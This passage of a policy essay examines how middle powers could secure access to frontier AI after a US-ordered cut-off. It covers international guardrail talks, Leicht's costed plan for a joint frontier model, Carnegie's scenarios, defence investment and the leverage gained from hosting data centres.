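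Britain is also asking others to accept principles that it hasn't put into its own law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. If the talks fail, Britain will have neither the agreement nor the legislation, and its institute will still depend on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

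### Talks without the middle powers

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. Those two governments have begun talking directly. In September 2026 they agreed to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

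The Chinese wording is close to what Burnham proposed soon afterwards. That could help the compact, since Beijing has already accepted the principle in public. It also shows that the two leaders hardly need other countries. Between them they have legal authority over nearly every frontier developer, so a joint limit on training would take effect even without G20 approval.

Middle powers could still help with verification, because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's AI tests. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, played a similar role in the talks on banning nuclear tests. From 1976, Swedish scientists chaired an international group that designed much of the seismic network now used to detect nuclear explosions. The network works well, but the treaty it was meant to support isn't in force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it.

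China also has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Xi has promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). China can offer members models and technical help as well as a part in the discussions, whereas Britain can offer testing expertise, which is useful mainly to governments already worried about frontier models.

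The EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. It renewed the effort after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, hoping that a weaker Trump would be more willing to agree, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. If that is right, the US election has improved the pact's chances more than any European spending programme has.

### Whether rules only manage dependence

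Critics of this approach object that a country that sets rules without having its own AI capability is only managing its dependence. Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks that domestic rules in middle powers never had more than a marginal effect on frontier developers and are now counterproductive. Countries without a frontier developer bear the disruption that AI causes and receive few of the gains, and a reporting duty doesn't change that. He thinks middle powers should regulate how people use AI instead.

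The June cut-off supports part of this objection. The EU can fine Anthropic or remove its models from the European market, but it cannot make the company supply a model that Washington has told it to withhold. The Commission's strongest sanction, removal from the market, would have the same immediate effect on European users as the American order did.

One reply is that countries often regulate products they can't make. In March 2019, after two crashes, Singapore and Australia suspended flights of the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did, although neither country builds airliners. China and Europe made similar decisions, which left the United States almost alone in letting the plane fly until it also grounded it. Boeing then had to redesign the flight-control software for every customer. Regulating imports in this way can save lives, even if a country still depends on foreign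 manufacturers.

But airlines had other aircraft, and a regulator's threat to ban a product is more believable when the public can manage without it. The larger the frontier premium, the more the Commission would hesitate to remove a model that hospitals and cyber-defence agencies rely on, and developers would know this. The EU's market power could therefore weaken even if the law stayed the same.

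This gives investment an indirect role in rule-making. A European fallback model could help without matching the frontier, as long as ministries and companies could work with it during a dispute. Without one, the most capable replacements that Europeans could run themselves would be Chinese open-weight models, whose developers haven't signed the code.

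## Pooled projects, defence spending and other routes to a shift

A fallback model is about the least that middle powers could build together. Some writers want them to pool funds and train a frontier model, which would cost about $500 billion over four years. No group of governments is publicly known to have budgeted for this. Other writers expect rising defence budgets, or data centres built for American companies, to improve middle powers' position. Hosting these data centres is much easier than a joint frontier project, but it mainly adds to the American lead. Nobody has tried the larger schemes, so the evidence consists of scenarios, rough budgets and comparisons with other industries. These can show what a scheme would require, but not how likely it is to work.

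### Carnegie's four scenarios

In October 2026 Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment published four scenarios, one for each combination of fast or slow progress at the frontier and a large or small frontier premium. They call the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More compute keeps producing dramatic gains, the leading companies find ways to stop distillation, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows quickly. American security agencies then push to restrict the best models. The authors think the best option for some countries in this world is to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The authors consider such positions valuable in almost every future, especially those that most threaten middle powers.

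Adoption should help most when the premium is small, because a free model then does most jobs nearly as well as the best closed one. *The Race Worth Winning*, a February 2026 Carnegie paper by Leicht and Dean Ball, makes the general case for adoption and treats it as a race middle powers could lead.

A sovereign frontier model is most valuable when the premium is large, but fast progress makes it hardest to afford. Building one would make the most sense if the leaders stayed well ahead while their costs rose slowly. That is probably one of the less likely outcomes because, as the Carnegie paper acknowledges, heavy use of compute may produce both fast progress and an advantage for the leading country.

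At the end of 2026, AI progress is clearly fast, but the advantage of frontier models over others is much larger in hacking than on general tests. A country's cyber-defence agency may therefore need a supply-chain bargain to secure access to frontier models, while its schools and hospitals would gain more from AI adoption.

### The case for a joint frontier model

Europe first gained access to a model with frontier hacking ability only ten days before the June order. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme, to European organisations on 2 June. The paper argues for a multinational AI partnership.

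*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, explains why pooling could save money. It compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Members would share the cost of writing, then each print as many copies as they needed under their own laws. If training costs T, running the model costs each country r, and n countries take part equally, each pays

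T ÷ n + r

instead of T + r. The essay puts training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. The full bill is much higher, because most research compute goes on experiments and unreleased models. But members would pay for those only once too, which strengthens the case for pooling.

The most detailed plan, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), came just after the June order. It assumes that the best AI will give its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the United States for access. Leicht usually advises governments to import American systems, but he thinks they need their own frontier model, whatever it costs, if both assumptions hold.

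He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would risk their security ties with Washington. A group of about seven founders would run the project like a private AI company, with offices in several countries. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company and keep officials out of technical decisions. The project could absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere, but not their management structures, since neither company has reached the frontier.

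| Item in Leicht's budget | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
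| American AI agents to help with the research | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and claims only that the order of magnitude is right. The chips in his estimate would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $190 billion to $228 billion at Epoch AI's typical price. He adds a premium for inexperience and a tight market.

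The staff budget looks too high. It allows $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or about $3.3 million each per year. It also allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, although at his stated pay of $5 million to $8 million a year they would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. Even halving the whole staff budget, though, would cut the total by less than 7 percent.

### Whether governments could pay

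Anthropic expects to spend roughly $450 billion by the end of 2030, so Leicht's budget is about what one leading company plans to spend over a similar period. Some of that will go on serving customers, an expense the project could mostly avoid at first, but Anthropic can pay for part of its next model out of revenue. Leicht expects a frontier model to help for only about three months unless the project keeps improving it, and he assumes governments would have to keep subsidising it. They might also have to push their own companies to use it instead of American models.

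Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. That is about half a percent of the founding members' combined economic output, but more than half of the EU's annual budget. Leicht compares the sum to Germany's special debt packages. The largest of these is a €500 billion infrastructure fund created in 2025, which spreads its spending over twelve years and keeps it within Germany.

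The EU could borrow the money jointly. International Monetary Fund staff argued in a 2023 working paper, cited by Brookings, that demand for common European debt could support substantial borrowing without raising overall costs. The obstacles are mostly political and legal. Changes to the EU's long-term budget need unanimous agreement, opponents would probably go to court to challenge common borrowing for a new purpose, and repayment of the EU's pandemic debt begins in 2028.

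### Chips, people and time

The project would have to buy its chips from Nvidia, an American company, while openly trying to end America's lead. If the US government refused to license the sales, Leicht proposes that the members withhold lithography machines and raw materials, and memory chips too if East Asian countries joined. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the sales, since it depends on these supplies and wants more customers.

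This threat is weakest at the start of the project, because the founding members would control ASML's machines but not South Korean memory, and losing that memory would hurt Nvidia fastest. Leicht doesn't expect South Korea to join. He also relies on American officials not taking the project seriously enough to stop it, so the danger of losing the chips would grow as the project began to succeed.

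The supply of researchers looks better. According to the OECD essay, 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes Europeans and Canadians who work in California, so it shows how many people the project might attract back, not how many it already has. Leicht would hire most of the project's technical staff from the leading companies because they would bring those companies' methods with them. He thinks this is becoming less feasible as the companies restrict what each employee knows and give more of the work to AI agents.

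The project would also need AI agents. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for frontier AI development, and its rivals might do the same. Until the project had a good model of its own, its researchers would probably work more slowly than those at the leading labs.

Leicht thinks the project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and by February 2025 its Grok 3 was among the leading models, which shows that this pace is possible. But xAI had one owner who could commit money at once, whereas the EU took 17 months just to open the tender for its gigafactories, and Brookings expects the first of them to start operating around mid-2028. Leicht also notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, a sign of how hard it is to stay at the frontier.

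Europe's planned computing power wouldn't be enough. The OECD essay projected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Even if all five had opened on time with Blackwell chips, they would together have had about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than today's largest single site. The essay also suggests training one model across several countries' computers, so that sensitive data can stay in its home country. French and British researchers are working on such methods, but no developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model across national computing centres.

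### Keeping the members together

Washington could try to persuade one member to leave rather than stop the whole project. In Leicht's example, it offers Britain large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. To discourage defections, he proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance and lose their stake if they leave. This would also make governments more reluctant to join.

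Members of Pax Silica might face pressure even earlier. Brookings points out that the State Department's draft letter about rival initiatives does not name China and is worded broadly enough to cover a joint project among American allies.

Past projects show how much organisation matters. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, capital and binding orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little money and no single organisation responsible for a product. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The OECD essay includes ITER, the international fusion reactor, among its precedents, but ITER's record is less encouraging than the essay implies. Its members signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to start the machine in 2016, but the current schedule has research operations beginning in 2034, and an 18-year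 delay would make a frontier AI project pointless.

### What sceptics would do instead

Forethought advises middle powers against a separate frontier project because it thinks they would find it very hard to catch up. It would prefer that they secure access to American models, partly because the countries that use AI may keep much of the benefit. AI needs factories, experienced workers and established businesses to be useful, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies could also keep prices down.

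If that is right, a country can do well with rented AI as long as the supply continues. Forethought suggests buying large stakes in AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access. But a company can't promise to ignore its own government, and Anthropic's contracts didn't protect its foreign customers in June. Liu (2026) also considers AI independence unattainable, and recommends partnerships between countries with complementary strengths in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*.

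Another objection is that Leicht makes the choice too stark. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to *The Moonshot*, argues that there is a good chance AI will split into specialised models and hardware, which would make it a mistake to spend everything on one general model. It also proposes a smaller joint step that allies could take before deciding whether to go further.

Leicht argues against having a cheaper developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. If Washington restricts access to the best models, he says, such a developer can't study or distil them and will fall further behind. If Washington doesn't, importing them is better. But his argument doesn't cover a sudden, temporary cut-off like the one in June. A six-month-old model would have been useful during those 18 days, and would be much more useful during a year-long ban on every American model.

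*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a joint project led by the United States, with its allies as partners. That would solve the chip licence problem, but allies would still depend on Washington for access to the result.

Leicht doesn't expect governments to attempt his plan. "In the real world, none of this will happen," he writes, and he returns to recommending access deals, American investment and faster adoption.

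### Industrial AI and the money so far

The Brookings plan from September 2026 focuses on AI for robots, factories and infrastructure rather than on matching the leaders. American companies are less dominant in these areas, but China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends starting with hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where governments may refuse Chinese equipment regardless of price.

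The pooled project would start with Japan's Noetra, which has attracted investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data around 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030. European and South Korean partners could then add money, factories and customers. Countries would get access in proportion to their contributions, and large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

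Brookings thinks the plan would require several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide only tens of billions. It proposes that government purchasing fill some of the gap. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, and 1 percent of that would be €20 billion. Firm orders would give developers revenue they could borrow against, as early airline orders did for Airbus. But most of this spending would pay for equipment and services, not training models, and trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

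If the plan worked, a foreign ban would do less damage to hospitals and factories, so access would be more secure. The plan wouldn't put a middle power at the frontier of general-purpose AI, and Brookings doesn't claim that it would.

The EU's gigafactories come closest to a joint project with a budget. The July tender offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money for up to seven sites, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The public money is about 2 percent of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost, and it would fund computing centres rather than a single developer. Noetra is also funded, but it is a Japanese project, and a wider coalition around it is still a proposal.

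A few countries already share computing power on a small scale. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how organisations in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled computers to make Apertus, the Swiss model, available to users around the world. The organisations shared the work of answering queries, but pooling saves the most in training. In October 2026, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported only that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate.

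### Defence money

Governments that won't fund a civilian AI project may still pay for military AI. Bego (2026) argues in the Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that this spending could help make AI multipolar. Military customers will pay extra for a supplier they trust, and their orders can help a young industry grow, as Cold War contracts did for Silicon Valley. Bego expects skills and technology to spread from defence to the rest of a country's AI industry.

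Her investment figures mostly concern military applications. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the 2024 total. Total private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion, with large sums going to companies that make autonomous drones and AI. In Europe, Chatham House counts 13 specialist defence-technology funds, at least five of them new in 2025, and the newest put $500 million into European companies.

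A country can build excellent drones without being able to train a frontier model. Some of the software Bego discusses runs on small computers inside weapons, and some adapts commercial language models for intelligence work. The start-ups' $7.7 billion, part of which went to American companies, is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Bego calls her conclusions speculative, and her paper doesn't cover artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human intellectual work.

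Defence budgets are nonetheless large enough to matter. EU members spent roughly €380 billion on defence in 2025, and Leicht's project would cost more than a quarter of that each year. If defence ministries started paying for very large training runs, Bego's argument would also apply to frontier AI. But the investors in her figures are backing companies that apply AI, which could make European armies less dependent on American suppliers without changing who builds the best models.

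### Data centres for American companies

Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition* proposes that democracies combine their land, electricity, capital and supply chains to build AI infrastructure. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Teddy Tawil, used a financial model to compare countries as locations for data centres and found that speed matters most. Opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the site's lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its value. A company should therefore be willing to pay at least double the American price for electricity if that lets it open a year sooner.

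The United States and the Emirates rank highest in this comparison, and Germany ranks last because its projects take longest. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India would move from fifth to second if its projects finished a year sooner. Governments can therefore attract data centres fairly cheaply by speeding up permits and grid connections. Subsidies would have to be very large to make much difference, since most of the money goes on computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere.

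These rankings measure a site's value to its owner, but the host country may gain much less. If American companies can't get enough electricity at home, foreign sites let them keep growing and help them stay ahead of China. The host gets construction work, tax revenue and perhaps faster local services. Chatham House concludes that the Emirates' investments allow the United States to reinforce its global dominance, and that countries in this position have few options if American priorities change.

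A host could threaten to shut down the site. If it supplies a share h of a developer's compute, and that compute grows by a factor k each year, closing the site sets the developer back by about

ln(1 ÷ (1 − h)) ÷ ln k years.

If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, losing 10 percent would set the developer back about four weeks, and losing half would set it back six months. Few countries are likely to host enough of one company's compute for the threat to give them much leverage, and any country that carried it out would struggle to attract another data centre.

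Forethought recommends asking for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for hosting. Caffarra (2026) objects to this kind of exchange in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, where Europe would help large American cloud companies with energy and permits. The June order supports the objection because it would have applied even to models already running in a European data centre. An agreement with the US government would be worth more than a company's promise, but no such agreement has yet survived an American attempt to restrict access.

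### A slump or a new method

Bego also suggests that a fall in AI companies' market value could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones. In The Plateau, a similar scenario from the Brussels think tank CFG, AI models still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open models that run locally. In reality, progress has been fast in 2026, so the scenario has already failed on its original timetable. A slump could still happen for financial reasons, but the Chinese and American companies that release the best open models might then lose their funding too, leaving Europe with older models to build on.

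A new way of building AI could reduce the value of the leaders' chips and experience. Yann LeCun's AMI in Paris and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero in Montreal are both looking for one. Leicht thinks such efforts are worth funding but unlikely to succeed, because a company with far more chips and researchers is more likely to find a better method first.

Even a discovery might not help the country that paid for it. The transformer came from Google, but OpenAI made the best-known early use of it in language models. If a laboratory in Paris or Montreal published a better architecture, American companies could probably test it at full scale within months, while the laboratory was still looking for enough chips.
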